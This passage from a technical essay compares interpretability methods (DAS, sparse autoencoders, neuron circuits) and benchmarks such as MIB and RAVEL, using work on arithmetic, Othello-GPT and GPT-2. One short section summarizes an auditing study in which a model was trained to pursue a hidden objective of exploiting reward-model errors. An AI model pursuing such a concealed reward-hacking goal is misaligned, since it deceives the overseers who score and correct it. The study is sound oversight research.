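Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They studied Llama3-8B in most detail, along with a larger Llama model, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. All four researchers later worked on MIB, so the benchmark's team had some reason to doubt the carry variable from the start.

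They analyze neurons inside MLPs, whereas MIB uses "neurons" to mean entries of the hidden vector. With about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, Llama3-8B could add, subtract, multiply and divide nearly as well as with all of them. Many of these neurons activate according to a simple rule about the input. For example, one is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when an operand is even or lies in a certain range.

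Each rule narrows down the answer, and many together can single it out. For 17+25, one neuron might promote results between 35 and 45 and another might promote results ending in 2. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules work independently and in no particular order.

They listed the types of rule they had noticed and assigned a neuron to a type if the inputs that activated it most overlapped enough with the inputs that the rule predicts. This covered 91% of the important neurons. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems that the rule applies to fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, more than on other problems. In another test, switching off neurons whose rules apply to a particular problem hurt the model's accuracy on that problem much more than switching off the same number of neurons with unrelated rules.

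These tests show that the neurons matter where the rules predict, but not that the rules describe the neurons exactly. The researchers report that some neurons stay inactive on inputs where the rules predict they should be active. They also acknowledge defining the rules in terms that people can recognize, so their account uses human-specified variables too, although the researchers chose those variables after looking at the neurons.

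### Rough size and last digit

In a third study of addition, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found two parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other computes its last digit from memorized facts about pairs of digits. For 17+25, the estimate might be "about 40", and the memorized fact would be that 7 and 5 give a last digit of 2. Peng and colleagues cite the study as an example of finding concepts that researchers had not named in advance.

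This study's method comes from *Circuit Tracing*. It builds a replacement model, in which a more interpretable component, trained to imitate the MLPs, replaces them. Researchers can then trace which features influence which others on a given prompt. One feature that Peng and colleagues list from the study responds to two-digit numbers between 10 and 20. Lindsey and colleagues check the connections they find by suppressing groups of features in the original model and seeing whether later features weaken. They warn that the method can miss some of the model's computation.

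### Whether the accounts agree

| Study | Quantities the model works with | Main test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Positions on circles and a line | Insert the fitted helix in place of the real vector | The step that combines the two numbers is unknown |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Many rules about ranges and remainders | Switch off the neurons for a rule | People defined the rules |
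| Lindsey and colleagues | Rough size and last digit | Suppress features and watch later ones | The replacement model is incomplete |

All three accounts combine approximate information about the size of the sum with exact information about its last digits or remainders, and none includes a carry.

The helix and the heuristics could partly be two descriptions of the same neurons. If a neuron is active whenever the sum ends in 2, its activity repeats every ten numbers, like a wave with period 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's important neurons do follow waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and their fitted waves kept about 75% of the real neurons' performance. Nikankin and colleagues agree with earlier work on addition that waves play a role, but call them only part of the mechanism.

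The clock and heuristics accounts disagree about whether the model ever represents the sum as a single quantity. In the clock account, one group of MLPs builds the sum and another reads it, while in the heuristics account, each neuron raises the scores of some answers on its own. The evidence for a single sum is strongest in GPT-J, where the nine-number helix for $a+b$ sometimes described the last token's vector better than 27 principal components. The evidence for heuristics comes mainly from Llama3-8B, a close relative of the model where the helix for the sum was weakest. Each account could be right about different models.

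The carry could still be decodable in a model that works this way. Write $u(n)$ for the last digit of $n$. Then

$$\text{carry} = \frac{u(a) + u(b) - u(a+b)}{10}$$

The carry is (7+5−2)/10 = 1 for 17+25 and (0+7−7)/10 = 0 for 30+47. A classifier with access to the three last digits could therefore predict the carry perfectly, even if no later layer uses the carry. But an interchange intervention on this combination of digits would also change the digits themselves, which the model does use, so the output would probably be wrong.

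### Black and white, mine and theirs

It is not entirely clear what variables the model uses for addition. Researchers better understand the variables a model uses for Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white pieces. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of legal moves, without ever showing it a board. They then trained classifiers to predict from its hidden vectors whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear classifiers did poorly and non-linear ones did well, so the model seemed to store the board non-linearly.

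In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear classifiers work well if the labels are "mine" and "theirs", where "mine" means that the piece belongs to the player about to move. These labels suit the model's task because the rules for legal moves are the same for both players. They also changed the model's predicted moves by editing its representation of a square along the classifiers' directions.

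The relation between the two descriptions explains the earlier result. For an occupied square, let $m$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs". Let $t$ be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The color of the piece, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is

$$c = m\,t$$

Color is the product of $m$ and $t$, and a product of two variables isn't a linear function of them. A linear classifier for color therefore fails when the data mixes turns, but a non-linear one can multiply $m$ by $t$.

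Now suppose a benchmark tests color with interchange interventions. The causal model takes the square's color from the counterfactual and keeps everything else from the base, including whose turn it is. In the network, the method replaces the base's $m$ with the counterfactual's. The square then has the color $m_c t_b$, where $b$ stands for the base and $c$ for the counterfactual, but the causal model predicts $m_c t_c$. These are equal only if $t_b = t_c$, that is, if the same player is about to move in both positions.

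In each row below, the base has black to move and a black piece on the square, so the piece is "mine":

| Counterfactual | Value of $m$ copied | Color predicted by the causal model | Color in the network after the swap | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black to move, black piece | Mine | Black | Black | Yes |
| Black to move, white piece | Theirs | White | White | Yes |
| White to move, black piece | Theirs | Black | White | No |
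| White to move, white piece | Mine | White | Black | No |

Suppose also that in every pair, the color of the square affects which moves are legal. If all pairs have the same player to move, the swap scores 100% and color looks like a variable of the model. If the pairs mix turns at random, the swap scores about 50%, even though the network and the feature are unchanged.

A researcher could easily create the misleading dataset by accident. Players normally alternate, so two games with the same number of moves usually have the same player to move. Matching games by length, perhaps to line up their tokens, would therefore give pairs on which color passes. MIB's pairs with matching tens digits have a similar flaw, because the carry and the answer's tens digit change together.

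Breaking the score down by type of pair would reveal the problem. The 50% average here comes from a swap that always works when the turns match and never when they don't, but a swap that works about half the time on every type of pair could have the same average. The breakdown would show that the variable under test differs from the model's in a specific way, and it would give researchers a good hint about what to try instead.

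On mixed pairs, DAS could give the square the right color by swapping $t$ along with $m$. But this would also change whose turn it is and flip the color of every other piece, so the legal moves would be wrong. A non-linear featurizer could avoid this by using $mt$ and $t$ as its coordinates and swapping only $mt$. Color would then score 100% on every pair, even though the later layers still use $m$.

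"Mine" and "theirs" are also ordinary concepts that any player would understand, so a human-specified variable can be wrong even when the right one is easy to name. These two concepts may not fully explain Othello-GPT, since Nikankin and colleagues mention later work that found the model predicts legal moves with many heuristics.

### Attributes that no supervised method separated

Nobody has independently worked out the model's variables for the city questions, but supervised methods give some hints. Huang and colleagues measured how often swapping the feature for one attribute changed each of the other attributes in Llama2-7B. All five of their supervised methods had particular trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude, although the methods train on different objectives.

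A failure by one method would be weak evidence, since plain DAS also mixed up many other attributes. For example, swapping its feature for continent changed the timezone 62% of the time. Multi-task DAS fixed most of these problems but could not isolate country from language or latitude from longitude, although language and continent could be separated.

A city's country largely determines its language, which might explain why country and language go together. This kind of explanation works less well for latitude and longitude. Huang and colleagues chose this pair partly because the two are only weakly related, but both have the same range of possible answers. Llama2-7B may store a city's position as one variable, or the two numbers may share some later step that produces coordinates, and the swaps can't distinguish between these possibilities.

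It's also possible that the model keeps the attributes separate in a form these methods can't find. All five methods select neurons or linear subspaces, and all were applied only to the last token of the city's name, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent tests would be.

RAVEL's overall scores hide these pairs. Iso averages over the five other city attributes, so failing completely to protect one of them costs at most 20 points. Multi-task DAS changed the latitude in 47.6% of trials. If the same feature changed the longitude equally often and nothing else, its Iso score would be

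$$\frac{4 \times 100 + (100 - 47.6)}{5} \approx 90.5$$

The actual score was 91.4, which looks like good isolation. Only a breakdown by pairs of attributes shows the problem.

By the same calculation, the choice of attributes can explain only part of the SAE's poor result. If country and language are one variable in Llama2-7B, no dictionary could separate them, and even a perfect one would lose up to 20 points of Iso on country. The SAE lost about 60, so at least 40 of those points must come from changes to continent, timezone, latitude and longitude, which multi-task DAS mostly left unchanged.

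### What a mismatch means for SAEs

For Othello-GPT, and probably for the carry, the human-specified variables differ from the model's own, as benchmark bias requires. The benchmark could detect this mismatch when the pairs were varied enough. But low scores for SAE latents on the carry don't show that the latents had found something better. The latents could represent the last digit of the sum and its rough size, or they could miss these too, and MIB would give them about the same score either way.

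The helix also gives some reason to doubt that an SAE would find the model's variables. Each number has two coordinates on the circle with period 10. An SAE trained to keep few latents active might not learn these coordinates, and might instead learn one latent for numbers that end in 7 and another for numbers that end in 8, much as the four-latent SAE learned "blue square" instead of color and shape. Such latents would be easy to interpret, but they would describe points on the circle and leave out the rotation that the clock account depends on.

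Lindsey and colleagues' results are more encouraging, because they found the two paths with features learned without labels. However, they also used those features to describe the model, so their results can't independently confirm that the features are the right ones. A more direct test would keep MIB's method but replace the carry with the last digit or the approximate size of the sum. If DAS scored high on these variables and SAE latents didn't, the problem would be the SAE's dictionary. If both scored high, the low scores on the carry would be due to the choice of variable.

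## Whether a high supervised score shows that the variable is the model's own

If DAS can score high on variables that a model doesn't have, its lead over SAE latents is poor evidence against the latents. DAS can't fit every variable, since it failed on the carry when the pairs of sums were random. But it can find directions that pass an interchange test even though the model doesn't normally use them, and more flexible featurizers can pass the test in models with random weights.

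### A direction that the network doesn't use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain the problem with a tiny network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The network sends $x$ through $h_3$. The neuron $h_1$ also equals $x$, but the output doesn't depend on it, so it is "disconnected". The neuron $h_2$ is "dormant", meaning that it is always 0 but setting it to another value would change the output.

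Take 1 as the base and 5 as the counterfactual. Swapping $h_3$ changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should, and swapping $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone changes nothing. But we can also swap along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$, which lies halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$:

1. The base vector (1, 0, 1) has a component of $1/\sqrt2$ along $v$, and the counterfactual vector (5, 0, 5) has a component of $5/\sqrt2$.
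2. The swap adds the difference, $4/\sqrt2$, along $v$. This adds (2, 2, 0) to the base vector.
3. The new vector is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The swap works for every pair of inputs because the disconnected neuron provides the information about the counterfactual and the dormant neuron affects the output. DAS could return $v$ as easily as $h_3$, since both give a perfect score.

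### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for such directions in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. The model should complete each sentence with the name that appears only once. An earlier analysis had found that some attention heads write a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads read it. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little.

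The researchers trained DAS to find one direction for this signal inside the MLP and another in the hidden vector after layer 8. The MLP has 3,072 neurons, and a matrix turns their activations into the 768 numbers that the MLP adds to the hidden vector. At least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations therefore can't affect anything later, so DAS has many disconnected directions it could find.

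In the table, "shift" is how much a swap reduces the model's preference for the correct name. A shift of 100% means the average preference is gone. "Flips" is the share of swaps after which the model chooses the other name.

| What the swap replaces | MLP, shift | MLP, flips | Hidden vector, shift | Hidden vector, flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
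| Only the part that later computation reads | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Only the part that it doesn't read | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Everything at that location | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and swapping the whole MLP has slightly the wrong effect. The direction in the hidden vector passes both checks. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most affects the later heads' attention, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

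Makelov and colleagues tested the MLP direction on new examples with different names, objects, places and sentence templates, but this didn't reveal the problem with it. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, so it would score badly on a benchmark like MIB, which counts changed answers. But in the larger GPT-2 XL, DAS found directions inside MLPs that did change the model's answers about facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Those directions also stopped working without their disconnected part.

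RAVEL and MIB mostly test hidden vectors between layers instead of neurons inside MLPs. Makelov and colleagues think the hidden vectors are safer, because everything the model computes at the last token has to pass through them. The argument is weaker for a city's token, since later tokens may already have copied information from it at earlier layers.

### Whether "illusion" is the right word

Makelov and colleagues call such directions an "interpretability illusion". In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, argue that good explanations can also meet this definition of an illusion. The tiny network shows how that can happen. Rotate its hidden vector into three new coordinates:

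$$g_1 = \frac{h_1 - h_2 + 2h_3}{\sqrt6}, \qquad g_2 = \frac{h_1 - h_2 - h_3}{\sqrt3}, \qquad g_3 = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt2}$$

The output is now $y = \sqrt2\,g_3 - \sqrt3\,g_2$. Since $g_2$ is 0 for every input, the network appears to send $x$ through $g_3$, which is the "illusory" direction $v$. The original $h_3$ is now a mixture of the disconnected $g_1$ and the dormant $g_2$.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this makes the labels in their small example artificial. They add that in a real model, a rotation like this would have to mix two separate parts of the network, the MLP's activations and the hidden vector.

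One could still say that the MLP contains two copies of the variable whose effects normally cancel, and that the swap changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible because the same would have to be true of nearly every MLP between two parts that share a signal. They seem right that the MLP direction is a poor account of how GPT-2 normally does the task. But the dispute shows that "the variable the model uses" depends partly on what counts as a part of the model.

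### Featurizers that can fit any algorithm

DAS can only rotate the hidden vector. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if the featurizer can be any invertible function. They prove that some featurizer then gives a perfect match between the network and any algorithm for the task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, as texts do, even if the list is infinite.
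- Different inputs produce different hidden vectors at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some hidden vector that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The Paris and Tokyo example gives a rough idea of why this works. Suppose the featurizer $\varphi$ splits each hidden vector into a part for the continent and a remainder:

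$$\varphi(h_{\text{Paris}}) = (p,\ r_{\text{Paris}}), \qquad \varphi(h_{\text{Tokyo}}) = (t,\ r_{\text{Tokyo}})$$

The swap produces $(t,\ r_{\text{Paris}})$. If no real input produces this combination, the featurizer can map it back to any unused hidden vector that makes the model output "Asia". It can do this for every pair, like a lookup table, even if the model has no continent variable. A rotation can't do this, because the vectors for Paris and Tokyo already determine which hidden vector the combination maps to.

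The theorem doesn't guarantee that training can find such a featurizer, so Sutter and colleagues tried training invertible neural networks as flexible featurizers. In their first task, a small network judged almost perfectly whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that both pairs matched or neither did. With rotations as featurizers, the scores for the variable "the first pair matches" fell sharply in the third layer. With the flexible featurizers, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer, so they no longer showed where the variable was. In networks with random weights, the flexible featurizers scored over 80% on an algorithm that compares each pair separately, where guessing would score about 50%.

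They also tested Pythia language models with between 31 and 410 million parameters on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The variable was the order of the names. The flexible featurizer scored 100% in randomly initialized models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover these models because they can't do the task. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible featurizer had nearly perfect scores from the start of training.

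Rotations, by contrast, approached 100% only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy during training. This is encouraging for DAS as MIB uses it. However, the scores were sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so Sutter and colleagues warn that rotations may also learn some of the task.

### What the restriction to linear maps assumes

Restricting the featurizer to rotations keeps the theorem from applying, but it assumes that the model stores its variables in linear subspaces. If the model stores a variable in another form, DAS can miss it, just as a linear swap would miss piece color in Othello. A researcher who allows non-linear featurizers can find such variables but can no longer trust a high score. Sutter and colleagues have no principled way to choose how much flexibility to allow.

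Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, report that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. Small recurrent networks do have such variables. This somewhat supports the restriction, but most researchers have searched with linear tools, which would tend to miss non-linear representations.

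Sutter and colleagues cite the number helix as evidence of non-linear encoding. This is compatible with that report, because the helix curves as the number grows but lies within a nine-dimensional linear subspace. DAS could swap that whole subspace without a non-linear map.

### The shared task's higher scores

The question became practical in the 2025 competition built on MIB. One team entered two extensions of DAS for localizing variables. The more flexible one adds a small neural network to the stage that mixes the features:

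$$\hat x = \tanh\big(W_d\,\mathrm{GeLU}(W_u x)\big)$$

Here $W_u$ and $W_d$ are learned matrices, and GeLU and tanh are standard non-linear functions. The simpler entry applies only the tanh. These are the best-layer scores in Llama-3.1, from the results that Arad and colleagues report:

| Variable | SAE latents | DAS | DAS with tanh | DAS with small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 72 | 83 | 89 | 89 |
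| Country | 57 | 64 | 79 | 78 |
| Language | 57 | 70 | 79 | 79 |
| Answer order, color questions | 65 | 91 | No entry | 94 |
| Carry | 55 | 65 | 65 | No entry |

For country, the supervised lead over SAE latents grew from 7 points to 22 even though the SAE and the model stayed the same, so the lead can't depend only on the SAE's quality.

Arad and colleagues, citing Sutter and colleagues, warn that non-linear featurizers can find features that aren't in the model. They call for more controls to check that the entries found the model's own variables rather than learning variables the model doesn't have.

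Two details make the results look somewhat less suspicious. First, the tanh entry did not improve the score on the carry, as a featurizer that could fit any variable should have. Second, Arad and colleagues write that the small network is used only during training. If so, the map that MIB scored may still be linear, and the extra network may have helped training find a better subspace. In that case, ordinary DAS underestimates how well a linear subspace can do.

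### Generalization as a test

Sutter and colleagues found that their featurizers scored low when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. The featurizers had apparently memorized facts about particular names, so the researchers suggest that generalization should be central to judging these methods.

Geiger and colleagues base a philosophical defence of causal abstraction on the same idea. They accept the theorem and its odd consequence that a network implements every algorithm for its task if any invertible map is allowed. They think researchers can still use such a map to control the network, but that it may lack explanatory value, because people usually want to know what a system will do on untried inputs or after more training.

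They illustrate this with the task about matching pairs. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. A different circuit could check the first pair and separately compute the final answer from all four objects. Those two values together determine whether the second pair matches, although the circuit has no variable for this. The natural algorithm is therefore a relabeling of the circuit.

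Suppose a child has learned the task with shapes and faces. If the child uses the natural algorithm and can tell up from down, we should expect the child to succeed with pairs of arrows too. The relabeled description of the circuit doesn't support that prediction. Geiger and colleagues expect good predictions when the algorithm's variables correspond to "vehicles native to how the system works", which is close to what "native variable" means here.

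They cite Huang, Tao and colleagues' *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) as evidence. That study used only linear maps and found that localized variables help predict how well a model will do on unfamiliar versions of a task. For example, a model that can tell whether a dollar price lies between two numbers may be given prices in Turkish lira. Roughly, the model answers correctly when it maps the new input onto the algorithm it already uses.

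This is better evidence than a high score on more pairs of the same kind, because the variable has to predict something DAS never trained on. Generalization isn't a complete test, though, since GPT-2's MLP direction still had its effect with new names and templates even though the model doesn't normally use it. New examples can expose a memorized lookup table, but finding a dormant direction requires checking what later layers use.

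### Finding where a causal model holds

An average score also conceals which inputs a hypothesis explains. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, propose a way to find out:

1. Keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate feature with DAS or another method.
3. Link two inputs if swapping the feature between them gives the predicted output in both directions, then look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs have links.
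4. Train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to the group.

They first tried this on a version of GPT-2 small they had trained to compute "($o_1$ and $o_2$) or $o_3$", where each part is true half the time. DAS found a feature for the final answer that scored about 78%, but the feature held $o_3$, not the answer. The main group consisted of inputs on which "$o_1$ and $o_2$" is false, so the answer is the same as $o_3$.

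The score fits this explanation. If the three parts are independent, swapping only $o_3$ gives the wrong output when the counterfactual's $o_3$ is false and the two inputs differ on "$o_1$ and $o_2$". The expected score is

$$1 - \tfrac12 \times \Big(2 \times \tfrac14 \times \tfrac34\Big) \approx 0.81$$

Li and colleagues recovered the rest of the algorithm by repeating the procedure on "$o_1$ and $o_2$". In this case, they found the right variables by following up on a mediocre score for a wrong one.

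They also studied how Gemma-2 2B finds an answer in a list of ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer". They hypothesized that the model uses the position of the relevant statement. This held for the first three positions and the last, but mostly failed in between. A rule based on position picked out new inputs on which 90% of swaps worked. A classifier on SAE latents picked out inputs on which 98% worked, so the latents contained useful information about where the human hypothesis failed.

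Li and colleagues' test of city languages in Llama-3.1 is harder to interpret. Multi-task DAS scored only 14.3% on new data, but about 98% within groups of cities that share a language, mainly English and Spanish. The researchers conclude that the subspace separates a few large language groups without representing language in general. But when both cities share a language, the swap should change nothing. A swap that did nothing would also score high within these groups and fail between them, so this pattern is little evidence that the subspace represents even English and Spanish.

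Researchers who choose a group because its swaps worked will generally find a high score within it. They can guard against this by testing the classifier in step 4 on new inputs, but they also need pairs in which the swap should change the answer.

### Controls in the main benchmarks

RAVEL and MIB include some of the checks that these studies suggest:

| Control | What it can reveal | RAVEL | MIB |
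|---|---|---|---|
| New entities or names | Memorized examples | Yes | Yes, at least for the Mary and John task |
| Questions whose answers should stay the same | A feature that carries too much | Yes | Yes, for cities |
| Scores for each kind of pair | A variable that only overlaps with the model's own | In detailed results | In detailed results |
| Swapping only what later layers read | Dormant directions | No | No |
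| A model with random weights | A featurizer that does the task itself | No | No |
| Arbitrary labels | Capacity to memorize | No | No |
| Predictions for changed tasks | A fit limited to the benchmark's prompts | No | No |

MIB also keeps private test data for most tasks, which makes it harder for entrants to tune their methods to the test. Sutter and colleagues note that CausalGym, the earlier benchmark for linguistic tasks, does control for memorization.

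The missing controls matter more for some results than for others. RAVEL's entity split tests methods on entities, such as cities, that they weren't trained on. Memorizing arbitrary labels wouldn't help a method on new entities, so memorization can't explain multi-task DAS's lead over the SAE on this split, but a dormant direction could still contribute to it.

Two of these controls would also require a change to MIB's rule of discarding every pair that the model gets wrong. A model with random weights would get almost every pair wrong, so there would be almost none left to score. And a benchmark that keeps only correct answers can't test whether a variable predicts the model's mistakes. If it did predict them, that would be some of the best evidence that the model uses the variable.

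## Whether dictionaries find the model's own variables

DAS can score well with a direction that the model doesn't normally use, but that doesn't show that SAE latents are any better. The benchmark-bias explanation needs separate evidence that dictionaries capture the variables a model uses.

### Grammatical number

The best-known evidence of this kind is *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025), by Sam Marks and colleagues. They studied how language models match a verb to its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". In some of the sentences, another noun comes between the subject and its verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", which needs a singular verb next.

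A circuit here is a set of latents that should reproduce the behavior on its own. To test one, researchers set everything outside the circuit $C$ to its average value and compute

$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is how much higher the model scores the right verb form than the wrong one. $M$ is the whole model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every part at its average. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit does as well alone as the whole model. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but removes the circuit and keeps everything else, so it should be close to 0.

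In Pythia-70M, about 100 latents and reconstruction-error terms accounted for most of the subject-verb agreement behavior, whereas about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half of it. Removing a few latents from the circuit destroyed the model's performance, but hundreds of neurons had to be removed for the same effect. People could also interpret the latents. Some tracked whether the subject was singular or plural, others detected the start of the clause between the subject and the verb, and others raised the scores of matching verbs.

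The SAEs learned these latents without labels for grammatical number. But Marks and colleagues ranked the latents by their effect on $m$, using pairs of sentences that differ in the subject's number, so they used the variable to select latents, as DBM does. A ranking has no parameters to fit, so it leaves less room for overfitting than a trained mask.

This is good evidence that dictionaries find the model's own variables, but not that benchmarks are biased. Number is a human-specified variable and the latents tracked it, so a localization benchmark that tested number in the same model should give these SAEs a good score.

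### Latents that several tasks share

A selection rule that doesn't name a variable would be stronger evidence. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, used such a rule on Gemma-2 2B. Their tasks depend on the prompt:

- **Copying:** find an earlier occurrence of a random word sequence and repeat the word that followed it.
- **Labels:** give the label that the prompt assigns to certain trigger words.
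- **Invented rules:** complete a sentence such as "Every storpist is a" from examples in the prompt.
- **Translation:** translate a word in the format that the examples set.

For each task, they took the latents that were active on at least 90% of the prompts and in nearly all families of similar prompts, and removed them together at the last token. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen latents with similar activation frequency and strength. The table shows accuracy on prompts the model originally answered correctly.

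| Task | Top-K SAE, latents removed | Accuracy | Random control | Standard SAE, latents removed | Accuracy | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% | 5 | 95.7% | 98.3% |
| Labels | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% | 25 | 76.5% | 93.4% |
| Invented rules | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% | 78 | 71.3% | 94.4% |
| Translation | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% | 27 | 89.9% | 98.7% |

The selected latents mattered more than the controls in every case. Some also recurred across tasks. In the top-K SAE, the reported overlap implies that four of the five latents selected for copying were also among the nine selected for labels, although the two tasks have different formats.

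So these dictionaries contain something the model needs. It is unclear what this is, because a latent active on nearly every prompt may carry general information about the situation rather than the variable that decides the answer. The size of the effect also depends heavily on the dictionary. Removing nine top-K latents nearly destroyed the model's ability to give the right label, while removing 25 latents from the standard SAE left it mostly intact.

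### A hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) tested whether people could discover something about a model that they didn't know to look for. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated it without knowing its objective.

Three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, using methods that included SAEs, behavioral tests and searches of that data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, so it couldn't use SAEs, and it failed. But it also lacked access to the training data, so its failure doesn't show that SAEs made the difference.

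Success in the exercise also requires less than finding the model's own variables. A latent that correlates with the hidden objective can lead investigators to the right documents, whether or not the model's later computation uses that latent.

### Unknown to the researcher

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are good for discovery. They observe that in the tasks where SAEs have disappointed, the researcher starts with a concept and acts on it. In one evaluation of 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers on SAE latents did not beat classifiers on the model's hidden vectors. In another evaluation, which covered 500 concepts, four methods detected the concepts better than an SAE did. Prompting and fine-tuning also worked better than an SAE for making a model mention a given concept.

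In the successful applications, the discovered concepts are themselves the result. One team used SAEs to find concepts that predict which news headlines people click on. Lindsey and colleagues used related methods to trace how a model adds.

Localization benchmarks also start from a known concept, so the argument implies that a low score on MIB is no reason to stop using SAEs for discovery. But the argument doesn't imply that the latents are native variables. The goal of the headline study, for instance, is to find properties of text that predict human behavior, and a latent can help with this even if the language model never uses it.

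"Unknown" also has a narrow meaning here. Peng and colleagues explain in a footnote that a concept is unknown if the researcher couldn't have named it in advance as the answer to their question. Their example is surprise, a familiar idea even to a researcher who didn't expect it to predict clicks. Hewitt and colleagues mean something much stronger when they write about machine concepts that people lack words for.

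Finding familiar concepts with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is little evidence that benchmarks are biased, because researchers can use those concepts as benchmark variables.

### The same circuits in plain neurons

The evidence from sparse feature circuits depends on a comparison with neurons, which a later study made fairer. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the subject-verb test on Llama-3.1 8B. They point out that earlier work had used the outputs of the MLPs as its "neurons". The neurons inside an MLP are natural units because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately. A matrix then mixes them into the output, so single output entries are not natural units in the same sense.

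Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from the neurons inside the MLPs were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP outputs. They also used a better method for estimating how much each neuron matters. With both changes, circuits of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness and were as small as those built from SAE latents.

A small, faithful circuit of SAE latents isn't evidence that the latents are the model's own units, because ordinary neurons can form such a circuit too. MIB's neurons are a weaker baseline than neurons inside an MLP because they lack the same special status, but SAE latents still mostly failed to beat them.

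Arora and colleagues then traced how Llama-3.1 8B names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. From 257 important neurons, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Suppressing any group except "state" changed the model's top answer.

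Lindsey and colleagues had already found the same six groups in a different model, using learned features. The agreement is some evidence that both models go through a "Texas" step, and that this step is not an artifact of the method used to find it. The evidence would be stronger if Arora and colleagues had formed their groups without knowing the earlier ones.

### Dictionaries with random parts

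If an SAE's score reflects what it has learned about a model, an SAE that couldn't learn should score much lower. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by setting parts of an SAE to random values and freezing them during training. Freezing the decoder fixes the direction of every latent. Freezing the encoder fixes the direction that determines when each latent becomes active, though training can still adjust the latent's activation threshold. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

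They trained these versions on layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B, using 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens of text. The first score column shows how much of the variance in the hidden vectors is reconstructed by SAEs that give each latent its own activation threshold. The RAVEL scores are for BatchTopK SAEs, a top-K variant that fixes the average number of active latents.

| Version | Variance reconstructed | RAVEL |
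|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | Up to 0.78 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. On RAVEL, only the soft-frozen version does, and its directions are less random than they sound. Suppose a latent starts in a random direction $r$ and the model has a real feature in the direction $f$, at right angles to $r$. Training can move the latent to

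$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

which satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $f$. Two random directions in Gemma-2's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent can therefore learn a good deal about $f$.

The frozen decoder is a cleaner control, and it scored at least 10 points below the fully trained SAE. A swap that does nothing scores about 50 points on RAVEL, so the trained SAE gained only 22 to 24 points over that baseline, while the frozen decoder's random directions gained 7 to 12. A RAVEL score in the low 60s is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found any of the model's variables, since a trained mask can reach it with random directions.

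Other tests showed even less difference between the frozen decoder and the trained SAE. On a probing task that uses only the best latent for each concept, both had an accuracy of 0.70. With tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept.

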